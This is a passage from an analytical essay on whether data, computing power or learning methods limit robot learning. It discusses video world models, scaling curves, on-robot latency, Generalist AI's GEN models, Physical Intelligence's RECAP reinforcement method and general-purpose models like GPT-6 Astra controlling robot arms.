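3. A second model, called an inverse dynamics model, looks at two frames and estimates the movement that led from one to the other. It learned to do this from real recordings of the robot, in which the movements are known.
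4. They train a policy on the generated videos and the estimated action labels.

The team began with 2,884 recordings of a humanoid picking things up and putting them down, or about 24 hours of data if each lasted half a minute. It then generated 50 videos for each of 14 actions that the robot had never performed, and trained a policy on those videos alone. That policy succeeded 43% of the time on average, ranging from 10% at closing a lunchbox to 95% at watering flowers. A policy trained on the real recordings scored 11%, helped by partial credit for picking up the right object. In rooms where nobody had recorded the robot, the policy trained on generated videos scored 28.5%, compared with zero for the one trained on real recordings.

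The video model presumably learned about watering flowers from internet videos of people doing it, and DreamGen put that knowledge into a form a robot could use. So the method mostly converts one kind of data into another rather than creating it from computing power, and it can only supply what the video model has already learned.

Generated trajectories also help with tasks that already have some real data. When each task had only 10 to 25 real trajectories, adding generated ones raised average success from 37% to 46% on the humanoid, from 23% to 37% on a research arm and from 21% to 45.5% on a low-cost arm. These tasks included folding towels and scooping sweets, which are hard to simulate with equations.

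In a simulated kitchen, Jang and colleagues generated up to 333 times the amount of human data. Success rose with the logarithm of the number of generated trajectories, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Generated data therefore also has diminishing returns, but the next doubling needs only more computing and more starting scenes. Training on generated data alone gave 21% success across 24 tasks. More real data still helps, because it makes the inverse dynamics model's labels more accurate.

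### Predicting the result of a movement

DreamGen's video model responds to a written instruction. For a robot to practise inside a video model, the model must respond to each of the robot's movements, including bad ones. That requires video with action labels, which most footage of people lacks.

In *DreamDojo*, another NVIDIA project, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) generate the missing labels with a small model. It compresses the change between two frames into 32 numbers, then tries to reconstruct the second frame from the first frame and those numbers. Because the numbers can't encode a whole picture, they end up describing what moved. The team used these "latent actions" as labels to train the main model on 44,711 hours of egocentric video. It then trained that model further on recordings of the target robot, using real robot commands in place of the latent actions. These recordings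 could come from just a few settings.

On one test with unfamiliar objects, pretraining on video without labels did not improve the main measure of picture accuracy. Using latent actions as labels did help, and came close to the result with precisely tracked hands.

The amount of video mattered less than one would expect from the headline figure. The team pretrained the model on one, two or all three of its video collections, then compared the model's predictions with real footage of the robot. The last column shows the published decibel scores as approximate changes in squared pixel error.

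| Human video used in pretraining | Hours | Average fall in pixel error over four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop tasks in the team's laboratory | 55 | 7.1% |
| The same, plus EgoDex | 884 | 8.5% |
| The same, plus crowdsourced video | 44,711 | 9.5% |

The first 55 hours therefore brought three quarters of the gain. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the crowdsourced video, because every run had the same number of training steps and only a third of the last run's steps used that video. Pixel error is also a crude measure of physical accuracy. But when 12 volunteers compared videos of unfamiliar scenes, model size again seemed to matter more than the extra footage. They judged the physics of the 2-billion-parameter DreamDojo better than that of a model trained without human video in 62.5% of comparisons, and preferred the 14-billion-parameter version to the smaller one in 72.5%.

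All this takes a lot of computing. Pretraining used 256 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. A faster version generates almost 11 frames a second on one H100, about the rate of the robot recordings, so an hour of imagined practice takes about an hour on the chip. A physics program, by contrast, can run thousands of simple robots at once on one chip. Even so, if an H100 rents for $3 an hour, an hour of imagined practice costs less than the roughly $10 Figure spends on an hour of raw footage.

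### Video models as policies

A video model can also control the robot. Runway, a company known for video generation, released the world-action model Praxis-1 in November 2026. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) says web video is as good as teleoperated robot video for pretraining, "which shifts the bottleneck" to how much general video a model can learn from.

Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports an experiment comparing web video with robot video as pretraining data. Engineers pretrained models from scratch on different amounts of video, fine-tuned them, and measured how far from the target each robot left an object. After 1,000 hours of video, the average error was 16.1 cm with web video and 16.0 cm with robot video, a difference well within the uncertainty.

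The two kinds of video may be equal partly because neither helps much. *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement, reports an error of about 18 cm with 10 hours of video and about 16 cm with 1,000, or roughly 1 cm less for each tenfold increase. At that rate, pretraining on all 307 million hours of YouTube would still leave an error of more than 10 cm. This extrapolation is rough, and a larger model might learn faster, but the experiment only weakly supports the idea that more video is now what robots mainly need.

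The finished Praxis-1 model has 27 billion parameters and succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on the simulated RoboLab-120 benchmark, compared with 28.0% for π0.5. It ranks fifth on NVIDIA's leaderboard, well behind a language-model agent that scored 86.0%. Its training data did not include the robot that Google used for RT-1, but after fine-tuning for that robot, it scored 80.0% in another simulator, compared with 52.4% for the original RT-1 policy.

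There is less evidence from real work. Runway reported that a humanoid from Noble Machines learned to handle warehouse planks from 30 minutes of examples and cleared a disordered pile in six of ten attempts (O'Shei, 2026, *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*). Thirty minutes is very little robot data for a new job, but a warehouse would need a far more reliable machine.

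Other world-action models also need less robot data than vision-language-action models. Pai, Achenbach and colleagues report that their video-based policy needs a tenth as much. In tests on real robots, DreamZero (*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, 2026) did more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models at new tasks and in new places. It updates the robot's movements seven times a second, even though it has 14 billion parameters.

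Researchers still dispute whether watching video can teach physics at all. In *WoW*, Chi, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained on passive footage learn how the world looks but have a brittle grasp of cause and effect. They trained a 14-billion-parameter video model on two million robot trajectories covering 5,275 tasks. They report that quality improves with scale, and their model scored 80% for physical laws on a benchmark they built themselves. But training on robot recordings alone did not stop the model from sometimes generating physically impossible events, so the team added a second AI system to criticise each video and rewrite the instruction.

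In Runway's experiment, robot video was no better than web video, which counts against the strong version of this argument. DreamDojo's results support a weaker version, in which a model learns more when it can connect what happened to what somebody did, and engineers can sometimes recover that connection from ordinary footage.

A comparison in NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* supports the same conclusion. NVIDIA trained two policies with the same recipe, robot data and computing power. One started from a base model and succeeded 28.1% of the time on RoboLab. The other started from a version of that model that had also trained on action data from several domains, and it succeeded 36.8% of the time. NVIDIA credits the model's architecture, but the action data seems the more obvious explanation.

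### Where should robots practise?

Simulators can already replace a good deal of real-world testing. Runway tested eight policies in its world model, and the simulated results had a correlation of 0.95 with real-world results. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* compares the simulated results with more than 16,000 human evaluations, though only for one type of robot arm on tabletop tasks. The method ranks policies but doesn't yet predict how often each will succeed. World Labs ran 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones for each version of a policy, and also found that its simulations ranked policies correctly.

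A simulator can rank policies well even if it makes every task a little too easy, because the error affects every policy. Simulator errors do more harm in training, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well. If a fault in the simulator lets a robot lift a box without gripping it, the policy will learn to do that.

In November 2026 the roboticist Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, argued that robots should do most of their practising in conventional physics simulators. Vedder reasons from the history of language models. Imitating text made them fluent but unreliable, partly because a confident guess usually resembles the right answer more than an admission of ignorance does. Reinforcement learning, which scores a whole attempt by its result, made them much more reliable. Robots trained on demonstrations are now similarly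 unreliable, and people can't keep correcting them by hand on every new task.

A language model's practice environment is trivial to build because the program only has to add each new word to the text. A robot's is harder. Vedder expects the winning method to be "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", which means reconstructing real scenes in a physics program, letting the robot practise there, and then moving the policy back to the real world. World Labs' hour-long runs, published four months earlier, are good evidence that this can work. The analogy with language models is imperfect, though, because a simulated cable only approximates a real one, while a mathematics problem is the same inside a computer as outside it.

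The start-up Embo is relying on learned world models instead. Embo (2026) announced $110 million in seed funding on 23 November. It plans to pretrain a single model on internet video, fine-tune it on data from its own humanoids, and then have it practise in "diverse imagined scenarios". Its team includes people who worked on Dreamer, a series of AI systems that also learned by practising in imagined scenarios. Chi and colleagues note that one version mastered more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Embo has not yet published any robot results.

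The choice between a physics program and a video model should depend on how each handles a robot's mistakes. A robot learning by trial and error often misses the cup. A physics program computes a miss as easily as a grasp. But most robot datasets consist of skilled demonstrations, and Gao and colleagues warn that video models trained on them often ignore unusual movements. If the robot misses and the model generates a successful grasp anyway, the policy learns that the failed movement works.

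That makes Vedder's route look stronger for rigid objects. Learned models are more promising for cloth, food and liquids, which the equations describe poorly, as long as their training data includes plenty of failures. The two approaches may also merge, since World Labs already uses generative world models to build the scenes for its simulations.

### What has to come from the real world

Either kind of simulator has to match reality, and engineers can only check that against real measurements. For a physics program the basic method is system identification. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* writes it as

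e* = argmin over e of Σ |x(t+1) − f(x(t), u(t), e)|²

Here x(t) is the real robot's measured state at time t, u(t) is the command it received, f is the simulator's prediction of the next state, and e is the set of unknown settings, such as friction and mass. The program searches for the settings that bring the simulator's predictions closest to the robot's measured states.

A robot's own body has relatively few such settings, and they change little from day to day, so engineers can measure them once and simulate the body for years. But every new object has its own settings. The program f may also leave out something that matters. If f has no term for a drawer sticking, for example, no value of e will make the simulated drawer stick.

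The scaling formula can take this into account with one extra term:

L = E + G + B/D^b

Here D is the amount of simulated data and G is the error caused by the simulator's mistakes. More computing power shrinks only the last term. Suppose that term is 0.20, G is 0.05 and b is 0.3. A hundred times as much simulated data cuts the last term to about 0.05. After that, unlimited simulation would reduce the error by at most another 0.05, about as much as fixing the simulator, which requires real data.

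*Here’s A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don’t Need A Billion Dollars* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Harry Mellsop, a co-founder of the simulation start-up Antioch, calls real-world data the gold standard. He recommends doing most of the training in simulation and using real data to correct the simulator. In CLeAR Group's *Simulation Distillation*, researchers at the University of Texas pretrain a world model in simulation and adapt it with real data, because adjusting a simulation-trained policy directly on a real robot can make the policy worse.

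One new task can require little real data, as the half hour of plank handling and DreamGen's ten trajectories show. But those policies succeeded only about half the time, and they started from models already trained on far more data. World Labs' policies seem much more reliable and used no real recordings as training examples, though someone still had to capture each task, with its objects and demonstrations, before the computer could generate more examples of it. With this approach, the need for real data grows with the number of different tasks and objects, and hardly at all with the hours of practice.

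## How far does computing power set the limit?

Computing power matters both when engineers train a model and when a robot runs it. So far, it seems to limit training less than data does. It is a tighter limit at run time because a robot has to react quickly, and this keeps most robot models small however much data their developers have.

The research group Epoch AI compared the number of arithmetic operations used to train robot models with the number used to train leading AI models of all kinds. By August 2025, the largest robot models for handling objects used about 1% as much computing as the leading models. That figure comes from comparing two fitted trend lines, and the gap is wider when individual models are compared. The largest robot model from 2025 in Epoch's dataset took 1.4 × 10^24 operations to train, while xAI's language model Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26, about 360 times as many.

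Much of the computing counted for robot models was used to train the language and video models they build on. Epoch counts all the training behind a model's parameters, so the total for a robot policy built on a vision-language model includes the computing used to train that model. The largest amount of robot-specific training Epoch found was about 10^23 operations, for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5, which is a five-thousandth of Grok 4's total. Epoch's count excludes the computing used for simulation and for generating training data, and including it would narrow the gap somewhat.

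Epoch concludes that compute doesn't seem to be what limits robot models. Many of the strongest ones come from companies that also train much larger models, so these companies could have used more compute but presumably saw little benefit in it. This argument is convincing for Google or NVIDIA, but less so for a start-up. Epoch suggests that scarce data and hardware constraints may be the reasons more compute isn't used, and expects faster progress if they ease, because so much computing power is already available. Its case for data scarcity rests on correspondence with roboticists and public commentary, not on an experiment. A company might also keep its model small because it has to fit on a robot, even with plenty of data.

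### How many operations is an hour of video?

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of world models developed at Meta. The models have 22 million to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot. Each model uses the earlier video frames and the robot's movements to predict a compact description of the next frame, rather than its pixels.

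The rule C = 6ND gives a rough estimate of the computing needed to train the largest model, but only after a decision about how to turn video into tokens:

1. The software divides each frame of 240 by 320 pixels into squares 16 pixels wide. That makes 15 × 20, or 300, tokens.
2. At five frames a second, an hour of video contains 5.4 million tokens.
3. The dataset has 15,022 hours of video, counting each camera separately, so it contains about 81 billion tokens.
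4. One pass through it with 8 billion parameters takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (8.1 × 10^10), or about 3.9 × 10^21 operations.

The team used frames of 480 by 640 pixels for part of the training. At that resolution, each frame has 1,200 tokens and the total would be four times as large. Using 30 frames a second instead of five would multiply the total by another six. The same recordings can therefore give totals that differ by a factor of 24, so a token count for video means little without the resolution and frame rate.

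The team counted the operations exactly, and its runs took up to 9.5 × 10^22 operations. This is far more than the estimate for one pass because training went through the recordings several times and included extra predictions that the simple rule ignores. The total is close to that of the largest robot-specific effort Epoch had found more than a year earlier.

### What more compute bought

For each computing budget, Zholus and colleagues found the model with the lowest prediction error. Larger models took the lead as the budget grew, and the lowest errors followed this curve:

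L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the number of operations, E is the floor, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. The exponent changes as C grows, unlike in an ordinary power law. The team fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and the curve predicted the errors of the two larger models to within about 0.001.

According to the curve, more compute alone would reduce error only slightly. With the published constants, the predicted error on real-robot recordings is about 0.223 at the largest compute budget, and 0.218 of that would remain however much compute was added. Ten times as much compute would reduce the error on these recordings by about 2%, and the error in simulated kitchens by about 5%.

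The money needed for that 2% reduction could buy a lot of data instead. If an H100 chip rents for $3 an hour and sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the largest run would cost about $200,000, and a run ten times as large about $2 million. At the roughly $10 that Figure spends per hour of footage, the difference would buy nearly 180,000 hours of video of people, 12 times as much video as RoboJEPA trained on. That footage would lack robot commands, but it would only need to produce a reduction of more than 2% to be the better use of the money.

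Zholus and colleagues similarly conclude that further progress will probably take more data, and more varied data, "rather than parameters alone". They inferred this from the shape of the curve rather than by varying the data, because they trained every model on the same recordings. More training meant more passes through the same demonstrations, so the floor E includes any error caused by having too few of them.

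The estimated error floor also depends on the formula used. An ordinary power law puts it at 0.075 in the simulated kitchens, not 0.171, which would mean that extra compute could still remove more than half of the error. But that formula predicted the larger models' errors less accurately, so the team's estimate of 0.171 is more likely to be right.

The gains from compute carried over to planning. The robot receives a photograph of the desired result, and the program predicts the outcomes of many possible sequences of movements, then picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the photograph. In simulation, models could move the gripper to a chosen position after about 10^20 operations of training, and could do so while holding an object after about 3 × 10^20. Pushing an object towards a target required about 10^22. All the models were trained on the same recordings, so the weaker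 ones were limited by compute rather than data.

More compute did little at first to improve reaching around an obstacle, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. The models had learned to predict only two steps ahead from their own predictions. When the team extended this to ten steps and added sharper images in the last stage of training, results improved steadily with compute. The better training method also lowered the fitted error floor, which is the estimated error that would remain however much compute was added.

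On a real robot arm, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded at 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rates were 60%, 30% and 21%. Doubling the model's size helped on all three tasks, but neither model is close to reliable.

### Why build a 50-billion-parameter robot model?

Most leading robot models have 5 to 14 billion parameters, according to *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), an article in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. Some developers are now building much larger models. In October, the little-known lab Nature Will released Natura-1, a 50-billion-parameter model for controlling robot hands, which Koetsier (2026) describes in *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence*. Amazon's FAR-1 has 62 billion parameters.

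DoNews, a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Nature Will built Natura-1 using a million hours of data on human experience. The headline of a 2026 NetEase article, *数百万小时、500 亿参数，自然意志的 Scaling 信仰*, gives the figure as "millions of hours" and describes the lab's approach as a faith in scaling.

Experiments by Generalist AI and Xiaomi's robotics team suggest that data isn't the only limit, since larger models kept improving where small ones had stopped, or succeeded more often with the same data. A developer with a million hours of data also has more reason to build a large model than one with 15,000 hours. By the method used in the RoboJEPA example, a million hours of video contains 5.4 trillion tokens, or 108 for each of Natura-1's parameters. RoboJEPA's largest model had about 10 tokens per parameter, and the language model Chinchilla had about 20. These ratios are only a rough guide,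 because video is much more repetitive than text, but they fit the conclusion that RoboJEPA was short of data and suggest that Nature Will may not be.

A larger model doesn't always perform better, though. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter world-action model, pretrained on video, images and audio, that took first place on the RoboLab-120 benchmark in September. It had less than half the parameters of the previous best open model and ran up to 3.95 times as fast.

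Compute used for general-purpose models may also help robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. By the fifth version, the painting was remarkably good. The blogger ameliakmichael argues that progress in robotics has depended only weakly on the most capable general models, because robotics labs mostly scale their own models on their own data. If models like Astra can control robots well, progress will depend more on general models, and some of the missing 99% of compute will already have been used. Painting is an easy first task, however, because the canvas stays still while the model computes its next move.

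### The robot has to act in time

A language model can take a minute to answer without making the answer worse, but a robot that takes that long to react to a slipping cup will drop it.

Larger models take longer to react on the same chip. A prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and two of RoboJEPA's smaller images together contain 600 tokens. Suppose a robot's onboard chip sustains 100 trillion operations a second. A 7-billion-parameter model would then need 0.084 seconds to process the two images, so it could respond about 12 times a second. A 50-billion-parameter model would need 0.6 seconds, six times as long as the 100-millisecond control loop that Koetsier reports for Natura-1.

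Natura-1 can avoid much of this work because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. But all the parameters have to be in memory. At two bytes each, 62 billion parameters take up 124 gigabytes, nearly all of the 128 gigabytes on Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's most powerful robot computer. Storing them at half a byte each would cut that to 31 gigabytes, with some loss of precision.

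World-action models need especially large amounts of computing power because they also predict video. DreamZero needs two of NVIDIA's GB200 data-centre chips to reach its seven updates a second. Chiam and colleagues estimate that this is roughly 20 times the computing power of one Thor, so a Thor would manage about one update every three seconds. Putting a data-centre chip on the robot isn't practical either, because the chip needs liquid cooling and draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts. The chip alone would drain a humanoid's battery, which stores about 2 kilowatt-hours, in about an hour and a half.

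Developers disagree about where the model should run. Figure runs its Helix model entirely on the robot, while Physical Intelligence runs the 5-billion-parameter π0.7 on an H100 GPU off the robot. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering cloud-hosted models for customers to control their own robots.

A model can hide the delay by planning a short stretch of movement, called an action chunk, and working out the next one while the robot carries out the current one. When Chiam and colleagues tested DreamZero this way, each chunk lasted 1.6 seconds. A single B300 chip could serve seven robots in turn, and 99% of the plans arrived within 1.16 seconds, before the robots ran out of movements. The test assumed the chip was close to the robots, with a network delay of only 10 milliseconds. It also used a shortened version of DreamZero's calculation without checking how well the robots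 would do their tasks. A robot following a plan made a second ago will still react late if something slips.

Splitting the work between two models can reduce that problem. A large model, which can run in a data centre, makes a new plan a few times a second, and a small one on the robot adjusts the movements hundreds of times a second. The robot can then keep moving while it waits for the next plan, although its quickest reactions depend on the smaller model. RoboJEPA's planning is still too slow for real-time control, because it takes several seconds with the largest model, even when several chips share the work.

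More training compute can't remove the limit that slow hardware on the robot puts on model size. In the scaling formula, a cap on the number of parameters N stops the term A/N^a from shrinking, so further improvement has to come from more data or a better method. Slow hardware therefore makes additional data more valuable.

### When recordings become plentiful

Learning from an hour of video takes far more computing than learning from the text a person reads in an hour, because the video contains 270 times as many tokens at the rates in the RoboJEPA example. The table gives the cost of training on one hour of video once. It assumes the same chip price and speed as before, and a model that uses all its parameters for every token.

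| Model size | 240 × 320 pixels | 480 × 640 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | $0.54 | $2.16 |
| 50 billion parameters | $3.38 | $13.50 |

If collecting footage costs about $10 an hour, as it does at Figure, it costs much more than one pass of training for the smaller model, but less than training the larger model on sharper images. If collection costs keep falling, a developer could therefore end up with more video than it can afford to train on, and extra money would then be better spent on chips than on cameras.

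Computing power has already limited Xiaomi's scaling experiments, where the team's computing budget covered only about a fifth of its recordings, though it trained its final model on the full set. Generalist AI could process recordings much faster than it collected them, so data was still its limit. None of these developers has shown that compute now limits its best finished model more than data does.

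## How far do learning methods set the limit?

Better learning methods have probably contributed to some of the largest recent gains in robotics, which are too big for extra data alone to explain. But most of these methods get more out of the data or learn from failed attempts that imitation would waste. They make the data shortage less severe, but their success doesn't show that the shortage never mattered.

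People learn manual tasks from far less experience than AI models do, which is the simplest reason to think that methods are the limit. Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 model on more than half a million hours of recordings, which is longer than a person is awake in 80 years. A teenager has had a fraction of that experience, only some of it spent handling things, and can learn to fold a cardboard box by watching someone do it once. So a much better way of learning must be possible. However, people also have touch and a brain shaped by evolution, and nobody knows how much of the difference those explain.

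Imitation also has a weakness that is easy to calculate. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the policy gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of finishing is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

To finish 90% of the time, the policy would have to get 99.9% of steps right, which means making a tenth as many mistakes. If mistakes fell with more data at the rate calculated from Xiaomi's results, that reduction would take about 2,000 times as much data.

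A policy that could recover from nine out of ten mistakes would get the same 90% without making fewer mistakes. But skilled demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a policy that only copies them has few examples of recovery to learn from. In practice, one mistake also makes the next more likely.

### What changed between GEN-0 and GEN-1

Generalist AI's *GEN-1* (April 2026) compares the new model with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 without pretraining. GEN-1 learned each task from about an hour of robot data. Its pretraining data contained no robots, so it also had to learn how the robot's body moves from that hour.

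| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The two models have the same design, so the rise from 19% to 64% comes from pretraining, meaning the recordings and the computing power used to learn from them.

The rise in success from 64% to 99% is harder to explain. The pretraining data nearly doubled, from 270,000 hours to more than 500,000, while failures fell from 36% to 1%. In Xiaomi's results, each doubling of the data cut failures by 19%. At that rate, the extra data would have reduced failures only to about 30%. Xiaomi's robots worked in unfamiliar rooms, so the same rate may not apply. But for data alone to explain the drop, failures would have to fall in proportion to about the sixth power of the amount of data, compared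 with about the 0.3 power in Xiaomi's results.

At the same time, Generalist AI also used more computing power, improved its pretraining and post-training methods, and added reinforcement learning, new forms of human guidance and new techniques for running the model. It did not publish a test that changes one of these at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. Some of the gain may be due to computing power rather than better methods.

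Much of the improvement looks like a reduced need for data. GEN-0 reached 99% on some tasks with more than 550 hours of task-specific data, and GEN-1 reached it with about one hour. The tasks may not have been equally hard, but the company also reports that GEN-1 sometimes matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data.

The 99% figure is better supported for some tasks than for others. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help, which a policy that failed 1% of the time would almost never do. It also folded 86 T-shirts in a row, but a policy that failed 1% of the time would have about a 42% chance of doing that, and one that failed 3% of the time would have about a 7% chance. The company chose which runs to publish, and it acknowledges that some tasks did not reach 99%.

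### Learning from one demonstration

In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that attempts a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. A person performs the task with a pair of handheld grippers, and the engineers put the recording into the model's 30-second memory. The model then controls the robot without retraining. Across ten short tasks, including opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time.

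Average success rose to 83% after ten small adjustments to the model's parameters, which used five minutes of data per task and changed the parameters by less than 0.15%. Generalist AI describes this training as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows". That seems right, since a robot can't learn how to grip things from a few seconds of video, but it can learn which of its existing skills to use.

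This makes robots compare less badly with people. A person who learns a task by watching it once also draws on years of general experience. Robots are now at a disadvantage mostly because they need more general experience first, and less because they need more examples of each new task.

It is also unclear whether GEN-1.5's ability to learn from single demonstrations came from better methods or more data. The company did not design the model to do this. It found the ability after more than eight months of pretraining, during which it kept adding recordings and computing power and also changed the model's architecture and algorithms. One suggested explanation is that manual work is repetitive. Someone who tightens one screw usually tightens another, so a model trained on long recordings gets a lot of practice at continuing what it has just seen.

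*Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, an article by Li (2026) for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, reports that Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, was cautiously optimistic. Fan warned that success after one demonstration depends on how close the new task is to the pretraining data. If a robot has already seen thousands of zips, it learns little from being shown one more. Generalist AI says it did not build the test tasks into the pretraining data, but it hasn't measured how success falls as tasks become less familiar. Li also notes that all the main figures come from the company, which has not published enough detail for anyone to reproduce them.

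### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Reinforcement learning deals more directly with accumulating mistakes, because the robot practises in the situations its own mistakes create. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, a vision-language-action model that improves in this way on real robots. The method, called RECAP, has five steps:

1. Engineers pretrain the policy on demonstrations of many tasks. They also train a second model, which looks at the camera images and estimates how many steps remain before the task is finished. An attempt that is going to fail counts as having a very large number of steps left.
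2. The robot attempts a task many times. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and sometimes take over by remote control to correct a mistake.
3. The second model judges each stretch of movement by whether it brought the robot closer to finishing than expected.
4. The training program labels the movements as good or bad, counting people's corrections as good, and trains the policy on all of them with the label as an extra input.
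5. When the robot goes to work, the policy always receives the "good" label, so it produces the kind of movement that went with that label in training. The engineers can then repeat the process with new attempts.

The judgement in step 3 is called the advantage. In simplified form, it is

A = V(before) − [n + V(after)]

where V is the estimated number of steps remaining and n is the number of steps the robot has just taken. Suppose the model expects 300 more steps, the robot takes 50, and the model then expects 220. The total has fallen to 270, so the advantage is +30 and the movement was a good one. If the robot fumbles its grip and the model expects 270 more steps after those 50, the advantage is −20.

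With imitation learning, the policy would copy the fumble unless engineers removed it from the data. RECAP learns from the fumble without waiting to see whether the whole attempt succeeds. How well this works depends on the accuracy of the second model's estimates. If that model scores a loose grip as a firm one, the policy will learn to hold things loosely.

Physical Intelligence reports that its learning method RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. According to Xiaomi's trend, halving failures by adding pretraining data would take about ten times as much data.

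However, RECAP still needs real-world data, including the robot's own attempts and the demonstrations, corrections and judgements of success that people must supply. It makes each hour of recording more valuable, because the robot practises exactly what it gets wrong. Simulated practice is far cheaper and works well for walking, but simulations can get friction and the movement of cloth wrong, and real attempts avoid those errors.

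A separate round of practice for every task would be slow. Physical Intelligence's later model, π0.7, avoids some of this practice by using prompts that contain more varied information than a simple instruction. The company reports that the model can operate an espresso machine without further training, about as well as models specialised for such tasks through reinforcement learning, and that it got a robot to fold laundry when that robot had never been trained on the task. At least for these tasks, broad training with richer prompts can replace some of the practice on each robot.

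### General-purpose models that control robots

GPT-6 Astra is harder to reconcile with the view that robot data is the limit, because OpenAI sells it as a general-purpose model rather than a robot controller. Two months before its release, Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic tested earlier general-purpose models in *Claude plays robotics* (2026). The models attempted kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, by giving movement commands for a simulated arm's gripper. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks, and many completed none.

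Astra did much better in the first trials on real arms. In an evaluation by the start-up Robocurve, it put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. Picking up a block leaves room for error, while a puzzle piece has to be lined up precisely and pressed in.

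The robot-infrastructure company XDOF ran a broader test of 16 tasks on a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, while GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, succeeded 41.2% of the time. The average has a statistical error of about two percentage points, which is too small to explain the improvement. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

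Playground, a firm that evaluates robot models, now ranks language models first and second in its index, ahead of every model designed for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading model's odds of success on them rose 21-fold. So Astra's trouble with the puzzle piece may not last, although most of the real-robot tasks in the index are still unsolved.

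These results would be strong evidence against a robot-data limit if Astra had seen very little robot data. 机器之心 reports that Astra controlled the arms without special robot training. But Vedder writes that it was the first publicly released vision-language model to be pretrained on both egocentric video and teleoperation data. Both accounts can be true if 机器之心 means only that nobody trained Astra for those particular arms and tasks. Vedder does not say how much of this data OpenAI used. If it was a few hundred hours, Astra would show that general ability can replace most robot data, but if it was millions, the results would look more like another success for scaling.

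How engineers connect the model to the robot also affects its success rate. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested several kinds of command. Switching from target positions for the gripper to a direction and a distance raised average success by 2.5 percentage points, while switching from target positions to joint angles lowered it by 5.8 points. In the trials that 机器之心 describes, Astra chose where the gripper should go and a conventional program calculated the joint angles.

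Tools and a few examples can help much more than that. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) gave Astra a few successful demonstrations of each task and programs for measuring positions, avoiding collisions and controlling contact. Astra turned the demonstrations into reusable skills and checked the result of each one before starting the next. Without any change to its parameters, the system succeeded 99.9% of the time on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark from which Berman and colleagues adapted their kitchen tasks. Astra could complete some tasks without the demonstrations, but Nie and colleagues did not find it reliable enough to keep what it had learned.

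Astra is also slow and expensive. Williams reports that it stops for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that in tests by the robot company Galbot, 50 attempts under Astra's direct control used 1.13 billion tokens, or about 23 million per attempt. Letting π0.5 carry out some of the movements cut token use nearly in half. Toropov's *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026) puts the cost at about $5 per attempt in tests by the data company Toloka. But in the harder of these tests, Astra picked out the right object 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional control software.

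At $5 per attempt, Astra is too expensive for sorting parcels, but it could be a cheap way to train a smaller, faster policy. Nie and colleagues suggest training that policy on Astra's successful attempts. A general-purpose model would then help by producing robot data, which still has to come from attempts in simulation or on a real robot.

### Can engineering get the first robots to work?

Goldberg proposes a different way to get robots to produce their own data. In the editorial that gave the 100,000-year estimate, he argues that companies should first build robots reliable enough for customers to pay for, using conventional engineering such as geometric models and programs that plan grasps and movements. The robots would then record data while they work, and the company would use it to improve them. Better robots would do more jobs and so collect more data.

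His main examples are Ambi Robotics and Waymo. Ambi's 22 years of parcel-sorting data contain about one package every seven seconds, and each one is a real attempt with a result. Customers pay for the sorting, so the data costs far less than data from a teleoperation centre, where people produce only recordings.

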